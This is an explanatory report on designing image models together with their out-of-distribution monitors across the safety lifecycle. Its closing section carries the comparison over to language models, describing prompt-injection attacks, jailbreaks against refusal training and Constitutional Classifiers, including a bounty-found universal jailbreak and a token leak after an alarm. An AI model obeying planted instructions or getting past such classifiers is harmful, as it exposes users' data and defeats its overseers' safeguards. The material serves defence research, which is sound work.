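Shared training data can also weaken both the model and its monitor. Hodge and colleagues describe a study in which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 outlier detectors whose training data contained wrong labels. The wrong labels clearly reduced detection, and many detectors could not separate outliers from ordinary images that the classifier had misclassified. Buying a monitor from another company would not prevent this problem if both companies used the same mislabelled data.

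A monitor that relies on the model's confidence is especially likely to miss the model's errors, because whatever causes an error may also make the model confident in it. In the test by Henriksson and colleagues, the classifier was wrong on some of the images it was most confident about, so no confidence threshold could remove all the errors without rejecting every image. Some of these errors may come from images that were counted as outliers but actually showed known classes.

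Monitors of different designs can still complement one another well. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the monitor of position and attitude missed 77 per cent of the detector's errors, and the monitors of image properties and internal values each missed 80 per cent. The three together missed 52 per cent, only slightly more than the 49 per cent or so expected if their misses had been independent. The overlap may have been this low because the monitors used such different information. However, each monitor was weak, so about half of the errors still went undetected.

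When two networks have difficulty with the same inputs, errors in one can be a useful warning about the other. Henriksson and colleagues describe an industrial process in which one neural network predicted the output and another helped to control it. When the predictions were poor, the control network also had difficulty, so engineers used the prediction error to decide when to switch to a conventional controller. This worked because they could measure the true output and compare it with the prediction. A car usually has no such measurement to show that it has misread a sign.

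### How training changes a monitor that reads the model

In 2026, Krumpl and colleagues tested the common assumption that a more accurate classifier also makes outliers easier to detect. They used 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They combined each version with 21 detectors that compute their scores from the network's output or internal values. Hendrickx and colleagues call such detectors dependent rejectors.

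The outliers came from eight test sets, which ranged from objects closely resembling ImageNet's classes to pictures of clothing, handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19 per cent, the original network's level, and declined slightly above it. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.38 below that level and −0.082 above it.

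When accuracy rises above the original level, detection declines only slightly, so higher accuracy is better seen as a poor guide to detection than as a threat to it. Across all the networks, the correlation between accuracy and detection was only 0.04. Earlier studies had found a positive relationship, but many compared networks of different designs and sizes, and those differences may have affected both accuracy and detection.

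Most of the networks below the original level had gone through adversarial training, so the improvement there partly reflects the harm done by that training. A network trained by the same procedure with an attack budget of zero, measured as the total change to the image, was 75.9 per cent accurate, and the detectors' average AUROC was 88.9 per cent. With a budget of 1, accuracy was 70.5 per cent and AUROC about 86 per cent. With a budget of 5, accuracy was about 56 per cent and AUROC about 74 per cent. Making a model robust to attack can therefore weaken the monitors that rely on it, although small budgets did little damage here.

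Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline above the original level to training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine images. These methods compress the network's internal values and narrow the range of its largest logits, so ordinary images and outliers overlap more. Detectors such as ReAct, which clips unusually large internal values, work best with the patterns that standard training produces, and they lost the most. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, scored an average of only 1.74 points lower than on the original network.

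Krumpl and colleagues found that the pairing of network and detector explained 21 per cent of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either one alone. The share rose to 33 per cent when they left out the hardest outliers. A detector's result on one network is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another, even if the two networks have the same structure. The researchers mainly tested one type of network, but a smaller test on vision transformers, a newer type, supported their main findings.

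The results also show how much a monitor's performance depends on which part of the model it reads. The table gives the AUROC for three detectors, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. KNN measures how close the model's internal values for an image are to its values for training images.

| Detector | Separating wrong answers from right ones (%) | Separating outliers from correctly classified images (%) | Separating outliers from misclassified images (%) |
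|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

Krumpl and colleagues value a high score in the last column, because they want detectors to recognise outliers and nothing else. For safety, the first column matters more. A system should withhold its answer on both outliers and misclassified images, so a monitor that confuses the two does little harm. GRAM is no better than guessing at catching the model's errors on ordinary images, while plain softmax confidence is good at it. A developer who chose GRAM for its stability would need another monitor for those errors.

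### Generalising to fog and flagging it

Training a model to cope with fog can remove the evidence that a dependent monitor uses to detect fog. Let h(x) be the model's internal values for a clear image of a sign, and h(x′) its internal values for the same image in fog. If training on foggy copies works perfectly, h(x′) equals h(x), and any monitor that reads only h gives both images the same score. This is harmless as long as the model reads the sign correctly in fog.

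The problem arises when training removes other differences too. Suppose a Chinese sign differs from a European one only by a faint line, and the model has learned to ignore faint lines because fog often hides them. The two signs produce the same internal values, so the model gives the wrong answer and a monitor that uses those values accepts it. A separate monitor could still detect the line, but it could also detect the fog and reject signs that the model classifies correctly. The image-property monitor in the runway study had this fault in heavy fog.

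Developers therefore want a model whose internal values ignore fog but still change when the sign is of an unknown class. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), Haoyue Bai and colleagues proposed a way to train for both. They use unlabelled inputs from deployment, which include ordinary images, altered images of known classes and images of unknown classes. Training moves the ordinary images well inside the region the detector accepts, instead of just across its boundary.

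This margin helps the detector accept foggy images of known classes. Suppose the detector rejects inputs with an energy score above 0, and fog raises the score by 2. If a clear image scores −1, its foggy version scores 1 and the detector rejects it. If training has lowered the clear image's score to −5, the foggy version scores −3 and the detector accepts it. Training also pushes the scores of unknown classes above 0, so the detector may still reject them.

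Bai and colleagues reported that their method did better overall than methods designed for only one of the two goals. Its main requirement is unlabelled inputs that contain the relevant changes, so it is better suited to updating a system already in use than to preparing a new one. PixMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no data from operation. It mixes training images with complex pictures such as fractals, and they reported that it improved both robustness to altered images and detection of unfamiliar ones.

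These results show that the two goals don't always conflict, but they don't prove that developers can achieve both without a tradeoff. Krumpl and colleagues cite a study of training with example outliers, which found that accuracy on known classes and recognition of unknown ones moved in opposite directions on large benchmarks. A developer should therefore measure both after each change in training, and test foggy images separately from unknown signs.

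### Matching the monitor to the outlier

A separated monitor is the best choice for plainly abnormal images and for conditions outside the operational design domain. It doesn't rely on a model that the input may already have disrupted, it can use another sensor, and its rules can be simple enough to verify. However, it may reject many inputs the model would have handled correctly, so its limits should be based on where the model fails in tests.

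A dependent monitor is better at catching errors on ordinary-looking inputs, because the input alone may contain nothing unusual. Softmax confidence takes almost no extra computation and is fairly good at ranking these errors below correct predictions. An integrated rejector such as SelectiveNet offers a small and unreliable gain that rarely justifies retraining a model that already works. A separated monitor trained on the model's past errors is worth considering when developers cannot read the model's internal values.

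Unknown classes that resemble known ones are the hardest outliers to detect, and integrating the monitor with the model helps more here. If a finished model has discarded the detail that distinguishes a Chinese sign from a European one, no monitor that reads only the model's internal values can recover it. Training the model on foreign signs can help it keep that detail. This works only for outliers that developers can foresee and collect, so a separate monitor with its own training data may still catch some of the others.

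The main remedy for fog and other changes that preserve the right answer is a better model. A dependent monitor can then check for cases in which the model still fails, while a separated monitor rejects fog denser than developers have tested. For adversarial examples, a separate monitor means an attacker has to fool two systems, but an attacker who can examine both may search for a single alteration that fools them both. Certified low confidence gives a firmer guarantee for altered outliers, but only against small changes.

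A system that faces several of these kinds of input will need more than one monitor. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the system can reject an input whenever any one monitor does, as long as the reason doesn't matter. Hodge and colleagues argue that the reason may matter, because a car may need to respond differently to a blurred sign than to a new type of sign. An input can also be both novel and ambiguous, so several monitors may reject it at once. The order in which the system consults them can then determine which reason it records and which fallback it starts.

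## Why are the two planned together across the lifecycle?

Developers plan the model and the monitor together because a decision about one usually changes what the other has to do. The operational design domain (ODD) sets the conditions the model must handle, and the monitor should reject inputs outside them. Tests of the model show which errors the monitor still has to catch, and the monitor's alarms later supply data for retraining the model. After retraining, developers have to recheck both the monitor and the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. Joint planning can introduce the same mistake into both the model and the monitor, so developers should share the requirements but use separate data, teams and tests for each.

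### Specification

At the start, developers decide which inputs the model must handle and how often it may be wrong. They also decide which inputs the monitor must reject and how many false alarms it may raise. Suppose the ODD of the European traffic-sign detector includes fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres. The model then has to read signs accurately down to that visibility, and the monitor has to reject images taken below it.

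Planning the model and its monitor separately can leave a gap between their limits. If the model's developers test it in fog with visibility down to 100 metres, and the monitor's developers set it to reject images only when visibility is below 50 metres, the car will act on readings from fog in which nobody has tested the model. If the monitor instead rejects every image below 200 metres, the car loses many correct readings.

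Moving the shared limit shifts work between the model and the monitor. Developers who can't make the model accurate at 100 metres' visibility could raise the limit to 150. The model's task becomes easier, but the monitor now has to reject every sign seen in fog with visibility between 100 and 150 metres. If such fog occurs in 1 per cent of driving time, a car that drives 400 hours a year would depend on its fallback for four more of those hours.

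The model and the monitor have to meet the error target together. Suppose a car that reads road signs may act on a wrong reading for at most 1 sign in 250. If the model misreads 1 sign in 100, the monitor can miss no more than 40 per cent of those errors. If the model misreads 1 in 200, the monitor can miss 80 per cent. Developers can therefore improve either part, as long as they measure the monitor's miss rate on the model's own errors, since the monitor may fail on the same inputs as the model.

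Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target for the monitor, such as a stated detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, because developers can't act on a request for "a robust OOD detector". They also point out that a monitor affects the whole system's architecture. The system must be able to redirect a decision in real time and alert a person or start a fallback, which is hard to add at the end of development.

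For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts both sets of requirements in one list. Under objective DA-02 in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA asks applicants, the companies seeking approval, to write down the requirements for the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the model. These include safety and performance requirements as well as ODD monitoring, data recording and "detection of OoD input data".

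Objective DA-03 asks applicants to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the operational domain, the conditions in which the wider system operates. The ODD may be narrower, for example by covering only milder weather. The aircraft may then fly in weather the model was not designed for, so the system needs a way to detect this and a fallback. In exceptional cases, the ODD may be wider in some respects to improve the model's performance. For example, developers might train a sign detector at distances of 5 to 120 metres even though the car uses it only between 10 and 100. A small error in the monitor's distance estimate would then not take the model outside the range it was trained on.

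The level of detail in the ODD depends partly on how developers write it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a structured process to a neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions and produced a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same task. More detail gives the monitor more limits to check, but developers must also find training and test data for more conditions.

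EASA's guidance is not yet settled law. The agency calls the second issue of its concept paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in a notice called NPA 2025-07, according to its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules of each aviation domain. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and more advanced automation that may run with nobody present.

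ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, complements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers whether engineers have implemented a specified function correctly, and ISO 21448 covers whether the function is safe enough even when it works as specified. According to slides by Critical Systems Labs, ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for a safety argument that developers build for each project, because its drafters did not think they could set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The developers of the sign detector would therefore have to choose and justify the fog limit and the error target themselves.

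One objective in guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is that an autonomous system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training data. Developers could meet this objective with a better model or with a monitor and a fallback, so they have to decide which part should handle which inputs.

### Data

Developers decide which images to train the model on, which images the monitor should treat as ordinary, and which outliers to test the monitor against. Hodge and colleagues recommend checking that the data covers the whole operational design domain, contains nothing from outside it, has no distortions from collection or processing, and is suitably balanced between and within classes.

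Long before installing an outlier detector in a car, developers can fit one to the training images and run it on recordings from trial drives. Suppose it flags 3,000 of 200,000 images. The developers inspect these and find that 1,600 show signs seen through a wet windscreen, 1,100 show temporary signs at roadworks, and 300 show advertisements that look like signs. Wet windscreens and roadworks belong to the ODD, so those images reveal two gaps in the training data. The advertisements don't belong to any of the model's classes, so they are better used to test whether the monitor rejects them.

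Filling a gap also changes the monitor's task. Once the model has learned the roadworks signs, the monitor should accept them, so developers have to add them to the monitor's set of ordinary images. They also have to remove the signs from any outlier test set, or they will count a correct acceptance as a miss.

Developers can generate substitutes for images that are too rare or dangerous to collect. Hodge and colleagues describe one method that generates examples along the edge of the training distribution. They also describe FodFoM, which combines several large pretrained models to create images close in meaning to the known classes but distinct from them. These images could help with near outliers like the Chinese sign. People can also study generated outliers to see where a detector fails. However, a generator may not produce what a car will encounter, so the final test should include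 real photographs.

Under objective DA-04, EASA asks applicants to set requirements for how complete and representative their data are and for the independence of the training, validation and test sets. In its guidance on DA-03, EASA adds that applicants should pay attention to rare cases and novelties, and define outliers "for their detection and management". *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) cites two further objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, as part of EASA's demand that applicants verify the ODD as well as define it. Developers who set a fog limit therefore also need evidence that their data cover fog up to that limit.

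### Training

Developers usually train many versions of a model before choosing one. Hodge and colleagues recommend running outlier detection on each version to check whether it covers the ODD, whether it is accurate throughout the ODD, and whether the ODD's limits need revising. Developers also need to test each version together with the monitor, because the most accurate model may not be the one that lets the fewest errors through. Suppose version A misreads 100 of 10,000 signs and the monitor rejects 60 of those readings, so 40 errors get through. Version B misreads only 90, but the monitor rejects 36, so 54 get through. If both versions cause the same number of false alarms, version A is the better choice, and only it meets the target of at most 1 error getting through per 250 signs.

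The type of monitor also affects the schedule. Developers can build a monitor that reads only the image while they are still training the model. They can't finish one that reads the model's internal values until those values are final, and if they change the model late, they have to fit the monitor again. Under EASA's objective EXP-04, applicants should design the system so that it can deliver "an indication of the level of confidence" in the output. For some models, developers will have to plan for that during training.

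Training may reveal conditions in which no version works well. Hodge and colleagues note that when outlier detection finds weakly covered areas, safety engineers currently refine the requirements or shrink the ODD. Shrinking the ODD saves work on the model, but it makes the car safer only if the monitor can recognise the excluded condition. A car can measure darkness, so developers could exclude unlit roads at night and have the monitor enforce the limit. Excluding signs with faded paint would achieve little if the monitor couldn't tell a faded sign from one in weak sunlight, because the model would go on misreading faded signs.

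### Verification

Independent testers then check the model on data that its developers did not use, often in a simulation or a mock-up of the real system. They decide whether the model meets its accuracy requirement. They must also identify its remaining failures, because those define the monitor's task.

Suppose the testers run version A on 50,000 new images from within the ODD. It misreads 500, the expected 1 in 100. They then run the monitor on the same images.

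| Type of sign | Misread by the model | Rejected by the monitor | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in spray | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Rare | 250 | 140 | 110 |
| An ordinary sign the model never learned | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 500 | 265 | 235 |

The system fails because it lets through more than the 200 errors the target allows. The developers had measured a catch rate of 60 per cent, but the rate is only 53 per cent on the testers' images.

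The table also shows where to improve the model. Spray causes more misreadings than the unlearned ordinary sign, but the monitor already rejects most of them. It can do little about the ordinary sign because those images look normal. If the developers corrected every spray error, 205 errors would still get past the monitor. If they taught the model the ordinary sign instead, about 140 would, provided nothing else changed. To do this, they would go back to an earlier stage, add examples or adjust the training, and have the testers repeat both tests.

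Hodge and colleagues suggest that the frequency and accuracy of outlier detection can be among the criteria for releasing a system, but they warn against treating any such score as a measure of safety. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time would still misread two signs an hour if the car passed 200 in that time. Whether that is acceptable depends on which signs it misreads and what the car does next, so testers also need to test the model, the monitor and the fallback together.

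### The safety case and the law

Before deployment, developers assemble the evidence in a safety case, which someone must approve. For the sign detector, the main claims might be:

- Within the ODD, the model misreads at most 1 sign in 100.
- The monitor rejects at least 60 per cent of those misreadings and nearly all images from outside the ODD.
- After a rejection, the car slows down or asks the driver to read the sign, and either response is safe.

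These claims depend on one another. The model's error rate holds only within the ODD, so the safety argument relies on the monitor to stop the car from using the model elsewhere. The monitor's 60 per cent figure holds only for the version of the model it was tested with. The claim about the driver depends on how often the monitor raises an alarm, since drivers who get a request every two minutes may stop responding. A safety case that argued for the model and the monitor in separate documents could easily miss these links.

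ISO/PAS 8800 supports this kind of argument. BSI's edition, *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, explains that the specification describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to construct "a convincing safety assurance claim". At this stage, developers also need an update plan that sets out the immediate response to an alarm, how engineers will assess what the alarm means, and how they will correct the cause.

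The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases, turns some of this into legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently on all three. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, so a company can meet the duty partly through what the system does when the model fails. As Owotogbe and colleagues summarise the Act, Article 16 makes the provider responsible for compliance, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

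*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 15 as one of seven articles that form the core of the Act's conformity assessment. The others cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Several of these requirements overlap in a monitored system. For instance, a log of rejected signs would help with record-keeping and also provide evidence about robustness.

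The Act applies differently to different products. Its Article 108 amends European aviation law, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the section that contains Article 15. Cars also have their own approval rules, so Article 15 would affect a car's sign detector mainly through those rules.

### Outside audits

Auditors often assess robustness and error detection under separate headings. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, divides reliability into separate risk areas, including robustness and "intercepting errors at model level". Assessors examine the risks, criteria and measures for each area and then summarise reliability as a whole. Separate assessment makes it harder to overlook a weak model because its monitor is good, or a weak monitor because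 the model is good. Assessors can then use the overall summary to consider how the two work together.

Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for a framework for auditing robustness from the research literature and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 per cent of the 5,504 ratings were in agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, which would matter to a car maker that buys its monitor from another company. The survey shows that practitioners find the requirements sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether they make real audits more effective.

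According to the study, a robustness claim must specify the conditions, the system or component, the behaviour it has to maintain and the pass mark. For example, one claim might be that the model reads 99 per cent of signs correctly in fog with visibility of at least 100 metres. Another might be that, in the same fog, the car acts on a wrong reading for at most 1 sign in 250. The second claim also covers the monitor, so evidence for the first does not establish it. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can come from interactions between components, so tests of the model alone may not support a conclusion about the system.

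The auditor's access also limits what an audit can show. An auditor who can only submit images and see the results could count the errors the monitor misses. But if the monitor uses the model's internal values, the auditor would need access to those values to find out why the monitor missed an error. Records of the training data would help the auditor check whether the model and the monitor were trained on data with the same mistakes.

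### Operation

Once the system is in use, each alarm needs an immediate response, but a series of alarms may show that the model needs to change. Suppose the monitor usually rejects 4 signs in 100, and in one country the rate rises to 7. Engineers look through the recorded images to find the cause. If the country has introduced a new sign, they need to update the ODD and retrain the model. If cameras have worked loose, the engineers need to repair them, because retraining on blurred images would hide the fault. If the model read most of the rejected signs correctly, the monitor's limits are probably too strict.

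Some changes are too slow to trigger an alarm on any one image. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot's monitor should detect at once, from plant growth that gradually changes a farm robot's view. If the contrast of road signs fell by 1 per cent a month as their paint faded, it would be about 11 per cent lower after a year, but each image might still be within the monitor's limits. To detect this, engineers have to compare collections of images taken at different times.

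Alarms are also a biased source of training data, because they contain only the errors that the monitor caught. A new version trained on them alone may keep making the errors that the monitor missed. Engineers should therefore also check a random sample of accepted images, although this takes a lot of work for each error found. If the monitor misses about 140 errors per 50,000 signs, a sample of 10,000 accepted images would contain about 30 of them.

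Guidance for both aircraft and cars covers AI systems in operation. EASA's concept paper calls for recorded data to support continuous safety assessment, performance monitoring and accident investigation, and recommends methods for detecting "model drift", a mismatch that develops when operating conditions move away from those in the training data. For cars, All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* (2025) reports that clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires continuous safety monitoring in operation, including field data, anomaly detection and controlled software updates.

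For cars, however, the text BSI publishes does not cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although it states that monitoring vehicles from outside can indirectly affect their safety. A system at the manufacturer's headquarters that uses AI to sort alarms and choose images for retraining could therefore be out of scope. The document can still serve as a reference where no more specific guidance exists.

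### Retraining

Retraining a model can make its monitor wrong even if the monitor has not changed. If developers train a car's model to read a new road sign but do not update the monitor, the monitor may still treat the sign as unfamiliar and reject a correct reading, which reduces availability. Updating the monitor to accept the sign before the model has learned it is more dangerous, because the car will act on wrong readings. The two updates should therefore reach the car together, or the model's update should come first.

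Even that order can fail if the monitor reads the model's internal values, because retraining may change those values for every sign. Developers then need to fit and test the monitor on the retrained model before they release either.

Hodge and colleagues say that a lasting shift in the data requires a return to the specification stage and an update of the ODD and the safety evidence. For the new sign, the developers would:

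1. Add the sign to the ODD and to the model's requirements.
2. Collect images of it for training, and separate ones for testing.
3. Retrain the model and refit the monitor.
4. Repeat the verification tests on old and new signs.
5. Replace the figures in the safety case and check that its claims still hold.

The fourth step has to include old signs because a model can lose accuracy on them while it learns new ones. Similarly, Owotogbe and colleagues say that robustness evidence can go out of date when the data, the model or the conditions of use change.

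Repeating every test after every change would be expensive. EASA's concept paper includes a table of the objectives that apply again when a company reuses an approved model under changed circumstances. For the other objectives, the company can rely on its earlier evidence. A simplified version of the table follows.

| What changes | ODD | New data | Training objectives | Requirements, including monitoring |
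|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Check the boundaries | Yes | Most apply | Apply |
| Application | Check the parameters and boundaries | Yes | All apply | Apply |
| Development environment | No change | No | All apply | Apply |
| Hardware and software that run the model | No change | No | Only the final check | Apply |

In the last column, DA-02 (ODD monitoring and outlier detection) and EXP-04 (the system's confidence in its output) apply in all four cases. A company that only moves the model to a new processor may keep its old training evidence, but it must still revisit the monitoring requirements. This is sensible, because the new processor might run the monitor too slowly for its alarms to be useful.

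A car maker could apply the same reasoning when fitting the sign detector to a van with a higher windscreen. This resembles a change of installation because the camera sees signs from a new angle. The developers would check the ODD's limits on viewing angle, collect images from the van, and test both the model and the monitor on them.

### Joint planning and the monitor's independence

Critics of joint planning can argue that it makes the monitor less independent. If the same people write the requirements for the model and the monitor, anything they overlook will be missing from both. For example, if nobody thinks of snow sticking to signs, the developers won't train the model on snow-covered signs or test whether the monitor rejects them. If developers repeatedly adjust the monitor to one model's errors, it may also catch only the errors they already know about. Under commercial pressure,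 a team responsible for both may relax the monitor to reduce complaints about false alarms.

The model and its monitor can share requirements but still be developed and tested separately. One team can train the model while another builds the monitor from different images, and a third can test both on data that neither has seen. The lifecycle that Hodge and colleagues describe already includes separate verification data and independent testers, and EASA asks applicants to specify how independent their data sets are. These measures would help against mislabelled images and excessive adjustment, and would make it harder for one team to relax the monitor unnoticed. In its 2026 paper, EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification, a formal approval for use, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The same principle of independent checking applies to a monitor,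 although one that misses many errors falls well short of full verification.

Separate teams would still miss the snow, because both would work from the same incomplete ODD. Hodge and colleagues call the difference between what a system should do and what its specification says a semantic gap, and they expect it to make outliers more likely once the system is in use. Developers can reduce the risk by asking a second group to write its own ODD and comparing the two. They can also include a monitor that flags anything unlike the training images, whether or not the ODD mentions it. Such a monitor might reject a snow-covered sign that nobody had thought of, but it would also raise more false alarms.

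Planning the two parts separately would not remove the risk either, since two teams working independently can both overlook snow, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same inputs. It would also bring back the gap between the fog limits and leave the monitor's developers unaware of which errors the model makes. The objection therefore strongly supports separating the data, the teams and the tests, but only weakly supports separating the requirements.

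## Does the same choice arise with language models?

Developers of language models face the same choice. They can train a model to indicate when it cannot answer, refuse harmful requests and ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads. They can also run separate classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI do both. The most detailed results are for Anthropic's classifiers. In the company's own tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Training models to indicate when they cannot answer has worked less well, and both approaches reject some harmless requests.

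### What counts as an outlier

Outsiders usually don't know what text a language model was trained on, so they can't tell whether a question is unlike the training data. Knowing would often not help, because a request for help with a weapon, for example, may closely resemble text in that data. Developers instead look for questions the model can't answer, requests it should refuse, and text that carries hostile instructions.

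Some questions have no right answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. They resemble the Chinese sign that matched none of the European detector's classes, except that a language model can explain what is wrong with the question. Other questions have a right answer, but a given model gets it wrong, so they are outside its model scope.

A harmful request is dangerous because the model might answer it correctly. The request is invalid because the developer's rules exclude it, much as an ODD might exclude thick fog. A car that detects fog still has to read the road sign correctly, but a system that recognises a harmful request has little left to do except refuse.

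Planted instructions mainly threaten agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or an email account. A web page might contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. Researchers call this prompt injection. The planted instruction doesn't change the right way to do the user's task, so the agent should ignore it and carry on, just as a self-driving car should obey a stop sign with an adversarial sticker on it.

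*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) divides defences into training-based ones, which correspond to robust design, and inference-time ones, which correspond to separate monitors.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can reward a model for saying "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which each prompt includes a sentence giving the reward c for abstaining, between 0.2 and 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than c. This is Chow's rule with the threshold written into the prompt. The same model could then abstain more readily on medical questions than in a quiz, without retraining.

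The main test of this skill is *AbstentionBench* (2025), which collects questions with false premises, missing details, out-of-date answers or answers that nobody knows. The 2026 paper used 8,220 prompts from it, of which 44.7 per cent were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would be wrong on more than half.

*AbstentionBench* found that even the leading models of the time did poorly on most of its datasets, and that larger models did no better. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate but abstention worse, probably because such training often rewards only correct final answers, so a wrong guess scores no worse than an abstention. A carefully written system prompt helped, but according to the paper, prompting alone probably can't make abstention reliable.

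*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. The paper's two-stage remedy made the models better at declining such questions without harming their reasoning. If a model's internal values already show that a question is unanswerable, a monitor that reads them might also catch some of these answers.

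*AbstentionBench* sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. It has no separate category for when a model behaves safely by abstaining on an answerable question it would have got wrong. It therefore tests whether a model can recognise questions without a right answer better than whether it can recognise the limits of its own scope.

### Training a model to refuse

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, developers have testers look for requests that draw harmful answers, then train the model not to give those answers. Like adversarial training for images, this method may cover only the attacks that testers found. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that in their early experiments, such training did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

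According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), new training made its model GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than its predecessor to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. OpenAI claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, but the overview includes no figures for either claim.

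### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

*SecPO* (2026) applies adversarial training to planted instructions. It assumes that the system labels each piece of text as a trusted instruction or as untrusted data, so the model can learn to follow trusted instructions and treat commands in untrusted data as ordinary text. The method doesn't cover systems without such labels or users who are malicious. Its main tests left out step-by-step reasoning, which many agents use.

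Models trained this way can learn to rely on superficial cues. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested several defences on two base models and found that the defences rejected most attacks, but partly by reacting to words common in attacks. Adding one such word to a harmless request raised wrongful refusals by up to 50 per cent. Accuracy fell by up to 40 per cent on topics that the defence's training data did not cover. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when their image classifier memorised the noise pattern in its training outliers.

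A separate filter can instead screen documents before the main model reads them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) tests this approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 agent tasks with planted instructions. The tests measure how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent completes its task without an attack, and how often it does so despite one. The last figure matters because blocking a whole web page to stop an attack might also stop the task, while removing only the planted line would let the agent continue.

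*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a method between the two. Developers add a few artificial tokens to the input (tokens are the small units of text a model processes). They adjust the roughly 20,000 numbers that represent these tokens until the model ignores planted instructions. The model's weights don't change, and the paper reports very little loss of usefulness. Finding the numbers takes about as much computation as training the model itself to resist planted instructions, but developers could in principle leave the tokens out when an application reads only trusted text.

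Developers can also limit the damage if an attack gets through. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists safety training against prompt injection as a model-level protection, and isolating the agent and limiting its network access as product-level protections. An agent without network access cannot send files to an attacker, even if it follows malicious instructions in a document.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

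Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models that screen what goes into and comes out of Claude, the company's main model. Sharma and colleagues built them in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and restricts help with obtaining or purifying certain chemicals.
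2. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Other software translated, rephrased and disguised these examples to make them more varied.
4. The researchers trained the classifiers on the results, along with a large collection of harmless text.

Much like an operational design domain (ODD), the constitution states which inputs the system should accept. When a new danger appears, developers can change its categories and generate new training data. The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because a classifier trained without examples of ordinary chemistry may learn to block the whole subject.

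The input classifier checks the request. After each new token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold. Because the classifier doesn't have to wait for the complete answer, users can read the answer as the model writes it.

### Protection and cost in 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict version. They invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field, and offered up to 15,000 dollars for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not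 have offered it to the public.

One reported jailbreak seemed at first to succeed because the software sometimes released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm. The classifier had worked, so the fault lay in the fallback. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, says the company's bug-bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

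An improved version refused far less. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. On a collection of artificial attacks, a Claude model with only its own safety training gave harmful answers 86 per cent of the time, and adding these classifiers reduced this to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers therefore missed about 5 per cent of the attacks that got past the model's training. They also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

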